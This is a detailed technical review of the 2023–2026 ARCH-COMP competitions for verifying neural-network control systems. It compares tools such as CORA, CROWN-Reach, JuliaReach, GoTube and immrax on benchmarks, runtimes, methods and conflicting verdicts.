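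Ladner also explains that the organisers do this because researchers have little incentive to publish their code once a journal or conference has accepted the paper, and later changes to libraries can break the code so that even its authors can't reproduce their results. Sasaki and colleagues report a milder form of this problem in JuliaReach, whose developers had to rework their libraries after updates to the Julia compiler significantly slowed the tool's older code.

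Ladner built the server at the Technical University of Munich and also helps to develop CORA, so one of the competing teams provides the computer on which every tool is timed. The public archive offers some protection against bias, because the other teams can rerun every submission elsewhere.

Not all ARCH-COMP categories use the system yet. In 2026 the system evaluated four AINNCS tools, five tools for nonlinear dynamics and two for affine dynamics, where the equations of motion are linear apart from constant terms. It evaluated no tools from the other four categories.

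The competition used the same machine in 2023, 2025 and 2026, with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory, running Ubuntu 22.04. Times from these years can therefore be compared without adjusting for hardware. The specifications list no graphics card (GPU), although CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one. If the server has none, these two tools may be faster on other machines than their 2026 times suggest. The repeatability reports for 2025 and 2026 don't mention a time limit either. Any time limit in 2023 allowed at least 68 minutes, because NNV spent that long on a single TORA controller.

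### What the running times still mix together

All the tools ran on one machine in 2023, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues put the times in a single table, with the fastest in bold. JuliaReach was fastest on eight instances, CORA on two and NNV on one, but CORA settled the most instances. CORA's average was also the fastest time listed for VerticalCAS. The times for that benchmark are not directly comparable, because CORA's and NNV's are averages over eight cases, while JuliaReach's is the time it took to falsify two.

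How a tool uses the server's cores can affect its runtime more than the amount of computation does. TORA's safety problem, labelled "remain" in the 2026 tables, took JuliaReach 66 seconds and CROWN-Reach 2.9 seconds. JuliaReach split the initial set into 240 pieces and analysed them one after another, taking about 0.27 seconds for each. CROWN-Reach, which uses bound propagation for the network, needed 12 pieces. If it also analysed them in sequence, each took about 0.24 seconds, and the difference in runtime comes almost entirely from the number of pieces. If it analysed all 12 at once, each may have taken up to 2.9 seconds, about ten times as long as one of JuliaReach's.

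The pieces are independent, so JuliaReach could also analyse them in parallel. On 64 cores, 240 pieces would take four rounds of 0.27 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds in total, ignoring the overhead of running in parallel. JuliaReach would then be faster than CROWN-Reach without any improvement in its method. The number of pieces would still show that CROWN-Reach's sets are tighter on this problem, at least with the settings each team chose.

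Those settings make a large difference. In 2023, JuliaReach used the same 240 pieces on the same type of machine and needed 25 minutes. That year its developers truncated the Taylor polynomials at degree 3 in the state variables and degree 8 in time. By 2026 they had reduced these to 1 and 3 and accepted a much larger error per step. With four state variables, a polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 terms and one of degree 1 has only five. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the last part of the improvement, from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 in 2026, to the reworked libraries. The looser settings probably explain much of the rest.

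The developers can choose such settings because they know the problems in advance, including which specifications are false. JuliaReach's developers start those runs from a state they already know leads to a violation, whereas CORA first searches for violations by simulation, even when the specification turns out to be true. On the unicycle, this search took 5.7 of CORA's 12.7 seconds in 2023. An engineer with a new controller wouldn't know whether it is safe, so CORA's time is closer to what that engineer would experience than JuliaReach's, which leaves out the work its developers did beforehand.

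Compilation may also affect short running times. Julia translates a function into machine code the first time a program calls it. This is a likely reason why, in 2026, JuliaReach took 0.022 seconds to verify the first VerticalCAS case and 0.001 for the second, although both cover ten steps with networks of the same size. immrax also compiles its code while running, but its times of 0.04 seconds on TORA are so short that they probably exclude compilation. The category reports don't define which of these steps count towards the running time.

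The tools also use different programming languages, MATLAB for CORA and NNV and Julia for JuliaReach. This makes small gaps in time hard to interpret, such as 5.3 seconds for JuliaReach and 6.2 for CORA on the less robust double pendulum in 2023. Large gaps are more informative. NNV took almost 800 times as long as JuliaReach on TORA's sigmoid controller, which a difference in language or start-up time is very unlikely to explain. NNV's developers attribute the spread among their own three TORA times to how they divided the initial sets.

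### Repeatable, comparable and correct

The server tests whether a run can be repeated. A tool passes if it installs from its Dockerfile and produces its results on a machine that its developers have not prepared by hand. All eleven submissions passed in 2025, and all eleven passed in 2026. A team can correct its submission and try again, so a pass shows only that the final version worked.

The procedure makes running times more comparable by removing the differences in hardware, but the teams still choose their tools' settings. Holzinger and Ladner point out that outside users usually rely on default settings because they lack the developers' expert knowledge. The organisers of the affine category have been experimenting with secret benchmarks, which they add in a standard format just before the evaluation so that nobody can tune a tool to them. AINNCS has no secret benchmarks, and it would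 need a common format for its problems before it could add them. Its organisers distribute the plants as MATLAB functions and the specifications as plain text, and each team translates them for its own tool.

The server records each verdict, but no step in the workflow checks the proof or compares the verdict with those of other tools. The team looks for results that differ from what it expects, so it can miss an error that leads to the expected verdict. Repeating a run is unlikely to reveal the error, because a faulty program will usually make the same mistake again. NNV, for example, gave the same doubtful verdict on VerticalCAS in 2020 and 2021.

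Teams can also introduce mistakes when they translate a problem for their tool. In 2023 the organisers supplied the networks in ONNX, a common file format, but some tools could not read all the input and output transformations in these files, including those in the docking network. A team that has to modify a network locally may end up analysing a slightly different controller, and rerunning the analysis on the server would not correct this. Other researchers can use the archived code to find the difference.

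## 2024: twelve problems, bound propagation and a statistical tool

CORA, JuliaReach and NNV returned in 2024. Two new tools joined them on the shared server: CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and GoTube, from DatenVorsprung, a company in Vienna. GoTube is the only statistical tool to compete so far. Its "verified" results come with a confidence level and are not proofs.

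The organisers kept the ten problems of 2023 but changed three specifications. They also added a new version of the cart-pole and a navigation problem, which tests whether a controller's training affects how easily tools can verify it.

### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds on the network

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, a tool that analyses networks without a plant. Both rely on CROWN, a method that encloses a network f between two linear functions. For a box of inputs x, it finds weights and constants such that

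W₁x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂ for every x in the box.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is the first neuron minus the second. This output always equals x, but a tool that looks at one neuron at a time can't see that. CROWN encloses each neuron between two lines, for example

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2 and −x/2 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2.

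CROWN then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces ReLU(x), which the network adds, with its upper line, and ReLU(−x), which the network subtracts, with its lower line. This gives x + 1/2. The opposite choice gives the lower bound, x − 1/2. In a deeper network, the first step produces an expression in the neurons of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the inputs are left.

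The lower line for ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1. A refinement called α-CROWN, which CROWN-Reach also uses, searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bounds. A forward method approximates each neuron without accounting for how later layers will use the result. Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that this makes the excess accumulate, while CROWN's backward pass takes the later layers into account and often gives much tighter bounds with moderately more computation.

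The slopes also preserve the dependence of the control on the state. Suppose the next state is x − f(x), which is always zero for the tiny network. CROWN's two lines bound it between −1/2 and 1/2, whereas separate ranges for x and f(x) give −2 to 2.

### Joining the bounds to the plant

For a discrete-time system, CROWN can also handle the plant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the library auto_LiRPA, on which CROWN-Reach is built, treats the network and plant as one computation, bounds the next state over all possible current states, and repeats this for each time step. A continuous plant keeps changing between the controller's readings, so CROWN-Reach passes it to Flow\*, as Sherlock, Verisig and ReachNN\* did.

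Flow\* describes the current states with a Taylor model. In the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CROWN-Reach's developers write that they combine these Taylor models "symbolically" with CROWN's linear bounds. The natural way to do this is to insert the state's polynomial into the bounds. The control then becomes a polynomial in the same variables, plus an interval that covers the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Flow\* can then compute the plant's states over one control period, with that control held constant.

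Shen and Chou, by contrast, write that earlier tools of this kind (they cite POLAR and CROWN-Reach) typically convert the Taylor model into intervals before applying CROWN and so lose the links between variables. This doesn't fit POLAR, which passes Taylor models through the network neuron by neuron. For CROWN-Reach, both descriptions could be partly right. Standard CROWN needs a box of inputs, so the tool may draw a box around the current states to compute the lines and then insert the original Taylor model into them. The control would still depend on the state, but the lines would be looser than necessary because they would also have to hold in the corners of the box, where there may be no states.

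Shen and Chou's own tool, DiffReach, avoids the box by writing the states as c + Az + r, where z stands for the underlying variables and r for the error. It treats this formula as an extra first layer of the network, and CROWN then computes bounds in terms of z and r. DiffReach also gives the upper and lower bounds the same slope, because two parallel bounds are equivalent to a linear Taylor model.

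A methods paper could clarify how CROWN-Reach makes the connection. The developers wrote in 2024 that they were preparing one, and the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues repeats that statement word for word. The code is public, but the competition reports describe the method in only one paragraph.

If the computed set is too large, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel. The developers call this branch and bound, a term that usually means splitting only the pieces that fail, but every split they report in the competition is a uniform grid. On the less robust double pendulum, they used 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 pieces and verified the specification in 68 seconds. JuliaReach needed only 72 pieces but took 25 minutes, so CROWN-Reach's advantage on this problem came from speed rather than tighter sets.

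The quadrotor problem shows the limits of linear bounds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to process its 1,024 pieces, while CORA, which refines its linear approximations, took 3.6 minutes.

CROWN-Reach also looks for violations by simulating runs from sampled starting states, and it falsified five of the eight VerticalCAS cases this way. In the other three, it bounded the scores of all the advisories at each step and showed that one advisory scored best for every state in the computed set, so it never had to follow more than one path.

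### GoTube: a tube around sampled runs

GoTube starts from a ball of initial states and, for each of a series of time points, solves the optimisation problem of how far a run can get from the central one. It simulates runs from many sampled starting states, finds the largest distance and enlarges it by a chosen tightness factor to allow for starting states it did not sample. The resulting regions form a tube around the central run.

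Suppose a system has one variable, the central run is at 1.00 after five seconds, and the sampled run furthest from it is at 1.04. With a tightness factor of 1.1, the tube at that moment extends from 0.956 to 1.044. If the specification requires the variable to be between 0.94 and 1.06, GoTube returns "verified".

The true reachable set might still extend beyond the tube, since a starting state between the samples could lead further away. GoTube limits the probability of this:

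P(the tube contains the reachable set) ≥ 1 − γ.

Its developers chose γ = 0.1 for all benchmarks, which gives a confidence level of 90 percent. The probability comes only from the random choice of samples, since the system is deterministic. If one repeated the analysis many times with new samples, one would expect at least 90 percent of the tubes to contain the whole reachable set. The figure does not mean that 90 percent of the starting states are safe.

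GoTube can therefore return "verified" for a controller that fails, which a sound tool never does if it is implemented correctly. Users can reduce this risk by setting a higher confidence level, but verification then takes longer. The developers suggest starting with a low level and raising it only if the result is "verified", because a specification that fails at a low level will not pass at a higher one.

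In return, GoTube avoids the wrapping effect. Its sampled runs all begin at time zero, so each region of the tube is independent of the one before and the excess does not accumulate. GoTube took 7.9 seconds on the quadrotor. It did less well on cruise control, where it took 90 seconds and JuliaReach took less than one.

GoTube's developers note that they computed the reachable sets for TORA, the double pendulum, attitude control and navigation only at the given time steps. These problems require the system to stay within limits or avoid a region at every moment, so GoTube could miss a violation between two time steps even if the tube contained every state at the steps themselves.

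### Harder specifications, faster runs

The table shows the 2024 results except those for the navigation problem. GoTube's verdicts are at 90 percent confidence, and a dash means no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified; 4.7 s | verified; 2.6 s | verified; 90 s | verified; 0.8 s | verified; 25 s |
| TORA, ReLU | verified; 15 s | verified; 2.8 s | verified; 5.0 s | verified; 184 s | verified; 20 s |
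| TORA, sigmoid | verified; 9.0 s | verified; 6.2 s | verified; 1.4 s | verified; 1.3 s | verified; 411 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | verified; 12 s | verified; 5.8 s | verified; 2.6 s | verified; 0.2 s | verified; 282 s |
| Unicycle | verified; 7.9 s | verified; 9.7 s | verified; 3.5 s | verified; 37 s | unknown |
| VerticalCAS | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 2 verified, 2 falsified (middle choice only) | 3 verified, 5 falsified |
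| Single pendulum | verified; 3.7 s | verified; 0.6 s | verified; 2.2 s | verified; 14 s | verified; 471 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown | verified; 68 s | verified; 5.7 s | verified; 25 min | unknown |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified; 4.4 s | falsified; 1.2 s | falsified; 1.2 s | falsified; 1.0 s | unknown |
| Airplane | falsified; 11 s | falsified; 6.6 s | falsified; 1.9 s | falsified; 2.4 s | falsified; 8.3 s |
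| Attitude control | verified; 6.5 s | verified; 3.3 s | verified; 11 s | verified; 4.5 s | unknown |
| Quadrotor | verified; 215 s | verified; 58 min | verified; 7.9 s | smaller initial set only | unknown |
| Docking | unknown | – | smaller initial set only | smaller initial set only | unknown |
| Cart-pole | smaller initial set only | unknown | verified; 40 s | – | unknown |

The organisers relaxed the requirements for both pendulums and the airplane, which all the controllers had failed in 2023. The single pendulum and the less robust double pendulum now meet their specifications. Tools therefore have to verify the whole initial set for these two problems, which is harder than finding one violating run, as in 2023. NNV had to split the single pendulum's initial set into 1,400 pieces (35 × 40), whereas JuliaReach needed 12. The specifications for the more robust double pendulum and the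 airplane are still false, but the violations come later. For the double pendulum, JuliaReach found one within 18 of the 20 control periods, compared with seven in 2023.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that the results improved despite the harder problems. The three returning tools, CORA, JuliaReach and NNV, did get faster, but they did not settle more instances. Counting the ten older benchmarks as 20 instances per tool, they settled 47 of 60 in 2023 and 46 of 60 in 2024. JuliaReach settled two more VerticalCAS cases, but CORA no longer settled the less robust double pendulum, and NNV no longer settled either double pendulum. NNV's table lists a time of zero for all its "unknown" results, so its developers may not have run those problems to the end.

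The largest speed-ups were on TORA, whose specifications had not changed. NNV's time fell from 4,074 to 411 seconds for the sigmoid controller, a factor of ten, and from 2,149 to 282 seconds for the ReLU/tanh controller. JuliaReach's time for the ReLU controller fell from 1,491 to 184 seconds, a factor of eight.

JuliaReach's looser settings, introduced in this edition, probably explain much of its speed-up. Its error tolerance for this problem rose from 10⁻¹⁰ in the 2023 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues to 0.03 in 2024. NNV's developers don't explain their speed-up. They split the initial set for the ReLU/tanh controller into 768 pieces, as in 2022, so a coarser split is probably not the reason. However, JuliaReach slowed from 1.0 to 4.5 seconds on attitude control.

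The reports also differ from the code on one detail of TORA. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the sigmoid controller's output as u = 11·f(x), but CROWN-Reach's developers note that the competition used u = 22·(f(x) − 0.5). If the last layer is a sigmoid, f(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the printed formula gives values between 0 and 11, while the other gives values between −11 and 11. A newcomer who relied on the printed formula would therefore analyse a different system.

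### Comparing a confidence level with a proof

Each tool has its own results table in the 2024 report. GoTube's table uses the same tick for "verified" as the others, and the confidence level appears only in the text. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results "impressive" but concede that comparing them with those of the four sound tools "may not be fair".

There are 23 instances, counting both navigation controllers. GoTube settled 22, CROWN-Reach 21, CORA 19, and JuliaReach and NNV 15 each. GoTube's one-instance lead over CROWN-Reach comes from the cart-pole, which no other tool proved for the full initial set in 2024.

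GoTube returned "verified" for 15 instances. If each verdict had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 15 were right would be about 21 percent. But sound tools proved 14 of them in the same year, and none contradicted GoTube. The guarantee seems to understate GoTube's accuracy on these problems. One reason may be that a verdict is still right when the tube misses part of the reachable set, as long as the missing states satisfy the specification.

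This agreement doesn't prove the fifteenth verdict. It also doesn't show how GoTube would do on controllers that fail for only a tiny part of the initial set, which are the hardest cases for any sampling method. If one millionth of the starting states led to a violation, 10,000 random runs would have a 99 percent chance of missing all of them. GoTube's margin is meant to account for such missed states, but no benchmark in the competition is known to fail for so small a part of its initial set. GoTube has not competed since 2024.

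### A benchmark about training

In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle. Its state consists of its position (x, y), heading θ and speed ν, and the equations are

x′ = ν cos θ, y′ = ν sin θ, θ′ = u₁, ν′ = u₂.

The network sets u₁ and u₂, each between −1 and 1, every 0.2 seconds. The robot starts at rest with θ = 0 and both x and y between 2.9 and 3.1. After six seconds, both coordinates must be between −0.5 and 0.5. The obstacle is the square where x and y are both between 1 and 2, on the straight line from start to goal.

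The range of each coordinate is 0.2 wide at the start and may be at most 1 wide at the end. Over 30 control periods, a computed range can therefore grow by at most about 5.5 percent per period on average. If it grew by 10 percent per period, it would end up 3.5 wide.

The organisers supplied two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. They trained the "standard" one by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, and the "robust" one by set-based training. Koller, Ladner and Althoff developed set-based training for supervised learning and worked with Wendl to apply it to reinforcement learning.

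Ordinary training runs the network on individual states and adjusts its weights according to the outputs. Set-based training replaces each state with a small set around it, such as a zonotope, and computes a set that encloses all the resulting outputs. It then adjusts the weights to make the output good for the task and to shrink the output set by pulling the possible outputs towards the set's centre.

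If the state is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, a network whose output changes three times as much as the state produces an uncertainty of 0.3 in the control, while a less sensitive network might keep it at 0.1. The less sensitive network is less affected by sensor errors and leaves a verification tool less uncertainty to carry into the next control period. Because training penalises the size of the computed output set, it can also favour weights for which the approximation of the neurons is tight.

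The table gives the results for both controllers. The tool immrax, which first competed in 2025, analysed the idealised loop with continuous feedback.

| Tool | Standard, 2024 | Robust, 2024 | Standard, 2026 | Robust, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | unknown; 8.4 s | verified; 14 s | verified; 412 s | verified; 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified; 130 s | verified; 21 s | verified; 135 s | verified; 22 s |
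| GoTube | verified (90%); 5.0 s | verified (90%); 5.0 s | – | – |
| immrax | – | – | no result | verified; 33 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified; 4.5 s | not verified | verified; 7.6 s |
| NNV | unknown | verified; 32 min | – | – |

The robust controller was easier to verify for every sound tool. In 2026 CORA took about 180 times as long for the standard controller as for the robust one, and could verify the standard controller only by recursive splitting (dividing pieces again where necessary). CROWN-Reach took only six times as long, although it needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. The time ratio understates the difference because CROWN-Reach processes pieces in parallel, and 25 pieces are too few to use all 64 processor cores.

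GoTube took the same time for both controllers. It follows actual runs and does not enclose the network in simpler bounds, so the equal times hint that the two robots behave about equally well from the permitted starting states. The training may have mainly reduced the tools' overestimation. CROWN-Reach's proofs support this, as they show that the standard controller also meets the specification.

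Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that such training makes verification easier. That is well supported for these two networks. The tools use different methods, so the difference is unlikely to be peculiar to one of them, or to arise only because set-based training and CORA come from the same research group.

However, all the tools analysed the same two networks. Reinforcement learning involves chance, so two runs of the same method can produce controllers that behave quite differently. The robust controller may, for instance, have happened to learn a wider path around the obstacle, which would leave more room for overestimation. To separate the effect of the method from chance, one would have to train several controllers with each method, preferably for more than one task, and compare how many pieces a tool needs for each controller. The competition reports also don't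 compare how well the two controllers perform apart from the specification, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, was lost in making one of them robust.

Shen and Chou's results on other systems make it less likely that the navigation result was a fluke. They add to the usual training loss a penalty that grows with the total width of the computed reachable sets, so training targets the growth of uncertainty over many steps as well as the network's immediate output. They tested this on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and on a quadrotor, with 1,000 random initial sets. The computed sets were much tighter than after ordinary training, and performance was only slightly worse. But they used DiffReach to compute both the training penalty and the reachable sets in the test, so the advantage might be smaller with a different tool.

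## 2025: a tool that analyses a different closed loop

CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV returned in 2025, and immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, competed for the first time. The organisers kept the twelve benchmarks of 2024 unchanged. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, every other tool in the history of the category had analysed the sample-and-hold loop. immrax can only analyse continuous feedback, in which the control changes with the state at every instant:

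x′ = f(x, N(x)),

where N is the network. A digital controller doesn't work quite like this, but the idealised loop is a single differential equation, so a tool no longer has to keep track of the last reading. immrax's developers submitted results for six of the 23 instances.

### One trajectory that bounds all the others

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, describe the first of the tool's two methods. It stores the reachable set as a box, with a lower bound aᵢ and an upper bound bᵢ for each state variable xᵢ. These bounds get their own differential equations:

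aᵢ′ = the smallest value of fᵢ over all states in the box with xᵢ = aᵢ,

bᵢ′ = the largest value of fᵢ over all states in the box with xᵢ = bᵢ.

Each side of the box moves outwards at least as fast as any state on it, so no state can leave. The equations for the bounds form an "embedding system" with twice as many variables as the plant. A single simulation of this system gives a box at each moment that contains every trajectory from the initial set. immrax doesn't need the exact smallest and largest values, because wider bounds from interval arithmetic are also safe.

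A box is still subject to the wrapping effect. In the earlier spring example, the computed range of angles is 0.51 wide after one second, about twice the true width.

Interval arithmetic can also discard the control's dependence on the state. Suppose the pendulum's controller sets the torque to −0.5θ, so that θ″ = 2 sin θ − 4θ. For θ between 1.0 and 1.175, adding the separate ranges of the two terms gives a range of accelerations 0.86 wide, although the true range is 0.54 wide. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead add the slopes of the plant and the controller before computing the range, which gives a width of 0.57. For a neural network, CROWN's linear bounds supply the controller's slopes. immrax used this method for cruise control.

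### Polytopes that turn with the system

For the other five instances, immrax used a newer method, which Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, developed to reduce the wrapping effect. It follows one central trajectory c and describes the set around it by inequalities:

l ≤ α(x − c) ≤ h.

Each row of the matrix α is a direction, and l and h limit how far a state can be from the centre in that direction. The states within these limits form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If α is the identity matrix, the polytope is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

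The directions can change over time. For a linear system x′ = Ax, immrax lets them follow α′ = −αA. The rate of change of α(x − c) is then

−αA(x − c) + αA(x − c) = 0,

so the limits l and h stay constant and the polytope fits the true set exactly. In the spring example, the sides turn together with the rectangle, and the computed range after one second is 0.26 wide, the true value.

For a nonlinear plant, immrax uses the slopes of f at the centre in place of A. This cancels the largest part of the difference between x and c, so f can widen the limits only through its curvature. CROWN bounds the network between two linear functions with the same slope, and the gap between them also widens the limits.

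The embedding system is now larger, but one simulation is still enough. For a plant with two variables and a polytope with four sides, the embedding system has ten variables: two for the centre, four for the directions and four for the limits. For a plant with six variables and a polytope with twelve sides, it has 54.

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system that settles into a repeating cycle and contains no neural network. They started from a box 0.25 wide and 0.0025 high and followed it for a little more than one cycle. The computed set passed completely through the initial box again, which they take as verification that the cycle is stable. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggested this kind of check in 2019 for extending proofs beyond a fixed time.

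### Why immrax is fast

On cruise control, immrax took 0.07 seconds, JuliaReach 0.6, CROWN-Reach 2.5, CORA 3.1 and NNV 27. Most of the other tools repeatedly construct a set, enclose its errors and simplify it before the next step, while immrax passes a somewhat larger differential equation to an ordinary numerical solver. immrax is written in JAX, a Python framework that compiles the whole calculation into machine code and can run many copies of it in parallel on a graphics card.

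Harapanahalli and colleagues measured the effect on a vehicle with a neural network controller. Their older tool, ReachMM, took 55.8 seconds to analyse 1,296 pieces of the initial set. immrax took 11.1 seconds on the same processor and 0.2 seconds on a graphics card. For a single piece, the graphics card was slower than the processor.

These times don't include compilation, and neither does the 0.008 seconds that Harapanahalli and Coogan report for the Van der Pol oscillator. Compilation can take much longer than the analysis. In another example, Harapanahalli and colleagues used immrax to design a controller that swings a pendulum upright despite small errors in the torque. Setup and compilation took 148 seconds, and the optimisation took 2.6 seconds. The competition times probably also start after compilation. If so, they measure how fast immrax repeats an analysis, not how long a first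 run takes.

The speed also comes with a loss of rigour. The proof applies to the exact trajectory of the embedding system, but both papers compute this trajectory with standard numerical solvers, which make small errors. Harapanahalli and colleagues also state that immrax does not bound rounding errors. Neither kind of error matters much for cruise control, where the margin is wide, but an immrax proof with a very narrow margin would be weaker evidence than one from JuliaReach, which encloses such errors.

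immrax was not the fastest tool on every problem. For the robust navigation controller, it had to split the initial set into 225 pieces and took 42 seconds, while CORA took two.

### The single pendulum: two loops, two verdicts

CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV all verified the single pendulum in 2025, but immrax returned "falsified" after 0.005 seconds. Its developers show a simulated run from the upper corner of the initial set, where θ = 1.175 and θ′ = 0.2. With continuous feedback, θ is still above 1 radian after half a second, when the specification first requires it to be in range.

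Both verdicts can be right because they are about different systems. A delay can help the controller, which is why it succeeds with old readings and fails with current ones. While the rod is swinging back towards upright, an old reading usually shows it leaning further and returning more slowly than it is. The controller therefore pushes harder than it would with a current reading, and the rod reaches upright sooner.

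A made-up example without gravity shows the size of the effect. Its controller sets the angular acceleration to −2.2θ − 2θ′. From the upper corner, continuous feedback brings θ to 1.005 after half a second, which is too high. If the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds the acceleration constant in between, θ is 0.994, which is low enough. The competition's network is a more complicated function of the state, but the same mechanism probably explains the two verdicts on it.

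The controller's margin must therefore be small. From the upper corner, it meets the limit by less than the difference sampling makes, which is about 0.01 radians in the made-up example. The older results also suggest a small margin, since the controller failed under sample-and-hold when the starting angle could be as high as 1.2.

As the control period gets shorter, sample-and-hold approaches continuous feedback, so this controller must start to fail at some period below 0.05 seconds. An engineer who moved the network to a faster computer and shortened the period could therefore make the system violate its specification. The proof under sample-and-hold covers only the period that the tools analysed.

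A proof for continuous feedback doesn't apply to the sampled system. immrax verified two TORA controllers under continuous feedback, but these controllers update only every 0.5 seconds, so the control can be based on a state up to half a second old. The other four tools verified both controllers under sample-and-hold, and their verdicts also match immrax's on cruise control and the robust navigation controller, so the choice of loop did not change the verdict on these four instances.

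### Attitude control

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues name attitude control as a second problem on which immrax's result differs from those of the other tools, but their report gives contradictory accounts of immrax's result.

The benchmark, which dates from 2022, is about a rotating rigid body. Three variables, ω₁ to ω₃, describe how fast it rotates about each axis, and three more, ψ₁ to ψ₃, describe its orientation. The rotation rates follow

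ω₁′ = 0.25(u₀ + ω₂ω₃), ω₂′ = 0.5(u₁ − 3ω₁ω₃), ω₃′ = u₂ + 2ω₁ω₂.

With s = ψ₁² + ψ₂² + ψ₃², the first orientation variable follows

ψ₁′ = 0.5(ω₁(s + 1) + ω₂(s − ψ₃) + ω₃(s + ψ₂)),

and the other two have similar equations. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets the torques u₀ to u₂ every 0.1 seconds. The organisers trained it to imitate a known nonlinear controller. For three seconds, the state must stay out of a forbidden box.

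| Variable | Starting range | Forbidden range |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | −0.45 to −0.44 | −0.2 to 0 |
| ω₂ | −0.55 to −0.54 | −0.5 to −0.4 |
| ω₃ | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0 to 0.2 |
| ψ₁ | −0.75 to −0.74 | −0.7 to −0.6 |
| ψ₂ | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| ψ₃ | −0.65 to −0.64 | −0.4 to −0.2 |

For every variable, the forbidden range either lies between the starting range and zero or ends at zero. A controller that brings the variables towards zero can therefore take them through all six forbidden ranges, but it violates the specification only if all six variables are in their forbidden ranges at the same time.

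CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified the attitude control problem in under six seconds. The table of immrax's results marks it as falsified, and the report's closing discussion says that immrax found counterexamples on both the pendulum and attitude control. But immrax's developers write in their own section that they "were able to verify the benchmark" with the polytope method. They show a computed reachable set and the forbidden box but mention no violating run, though they show one for the pendulum. The 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues repeats the "falsified" mark and the sentence about verification, and again lists attitude control among the problems with different outcomes.

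The wording of the benchmark may have caused the confusion. Its 2025 description ends, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." If "specification" here means that the system reaches the forbidden box, a proof that it never does would show that the specification "does not hold", and someone might record this as "falsified". The discussion could then have been based on the literal meaning of the mark in the table. However, the other teams recorded the same finding as "verified".

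A real violation under continuous feedback is also possible, as the pendulum shows. It seems less likely here, because three tools proved the property without reporting any splitting, which suggests that the sampled system avoids the box by more than a tiny margin. The published reports don't settle the question, but rerunning the archived immrax submission could, by showing whether it produces a trajectory that enters the box.

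### The 2025 results and NNV's last entry

The table shows all the 2025 results. immrax's verdicts are for continuous feedback, and a dash means no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified; 3.1 s | verified; 2.5 s | verified; 0.07 s | verified; 0.6 s | verified; 27 s |
| TORA, ReLU | verified; 9.7 s | verified; 2.8 s | – | verified; 232 s | verified; 25 s |
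| TORA, sigmoid | verified; 6.0 s | verified; 5.3 s | verified; 0.02 s | verified; 0.5 s | verified; 118 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | verified; 3.2 s | verified; 7.5 s | verified; 0.02 s | verified; 0.4 s | verified; 64 s |
| Unicycle | verified; 8.1 s | verified; 10 s | – | verified; 16 s | unknown |
| VerticalCAS | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | – | 2 verified, 2 falsified (middle choice only) | 3 verified, 5 falsified |
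| Single pendulum | verified; 3.8 s | verified; 0.6 s | falsified; 0.005 s | verified; 11 s | verified; 99 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown | verified; 67 s | – | verified; 40 min | unknown |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified; 5.2 s | falsified; 1.2 s | – | falsified; 0.8 s | unknown |
| Airplane | falsified; 2.7 s | falsified; 5.6 s | – | falsified; 4.7 s | falsified; 36 s |
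| Attitude control | verified; 3.4 s | verified; 3.5 s | contradictory; 0.5 s | verified; 5.7 s | unknown |
| Quadrotor | verified; 30 s | verified; 58 min | – | smaller initial set only | unknown |
| Docking | unknown | – | – | smaller initial set only | unknown |
| Navigation, standard | verified; 423 s | verified; 129 s | – | not verified | unknown |
| Navigation, robust | verified; 2.0 s | verified; 21 s | verified; 42 s | verified; 5.2 s | verified; 405 s |
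| Cart-pole | smaller initial set only | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The four returning tools settled only one more instance than in 2024. CORA succeeded on the standard navigation controller, where it had failed the year before. Its developers had retuned its settings for every benchmark, and its time for the quadrotor fell from 215 to 30 seconds. JuliaReach took 40 minutes for the less robust double pendulum, up from 25, perhaps because of the compiler updates that slowed its older code.

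NNV settled 15 of 23 instances, the same number as in 2024, but was more than three times as fast on several of them. Its time for the robust navigation controller fell from 32 minutes to under seven, and its time for the single pendulum fell from 471 seconds to 99. It again split the pendulum's initial set into 1,400 pieces, so the speedup did not come from using fewer pieces. NNV took about 0.07 seconds per piece, compared with 0.9 for JuliaReach, but its looser sets required so many more pieces than JuliaReach's 12 that it was slower overall.

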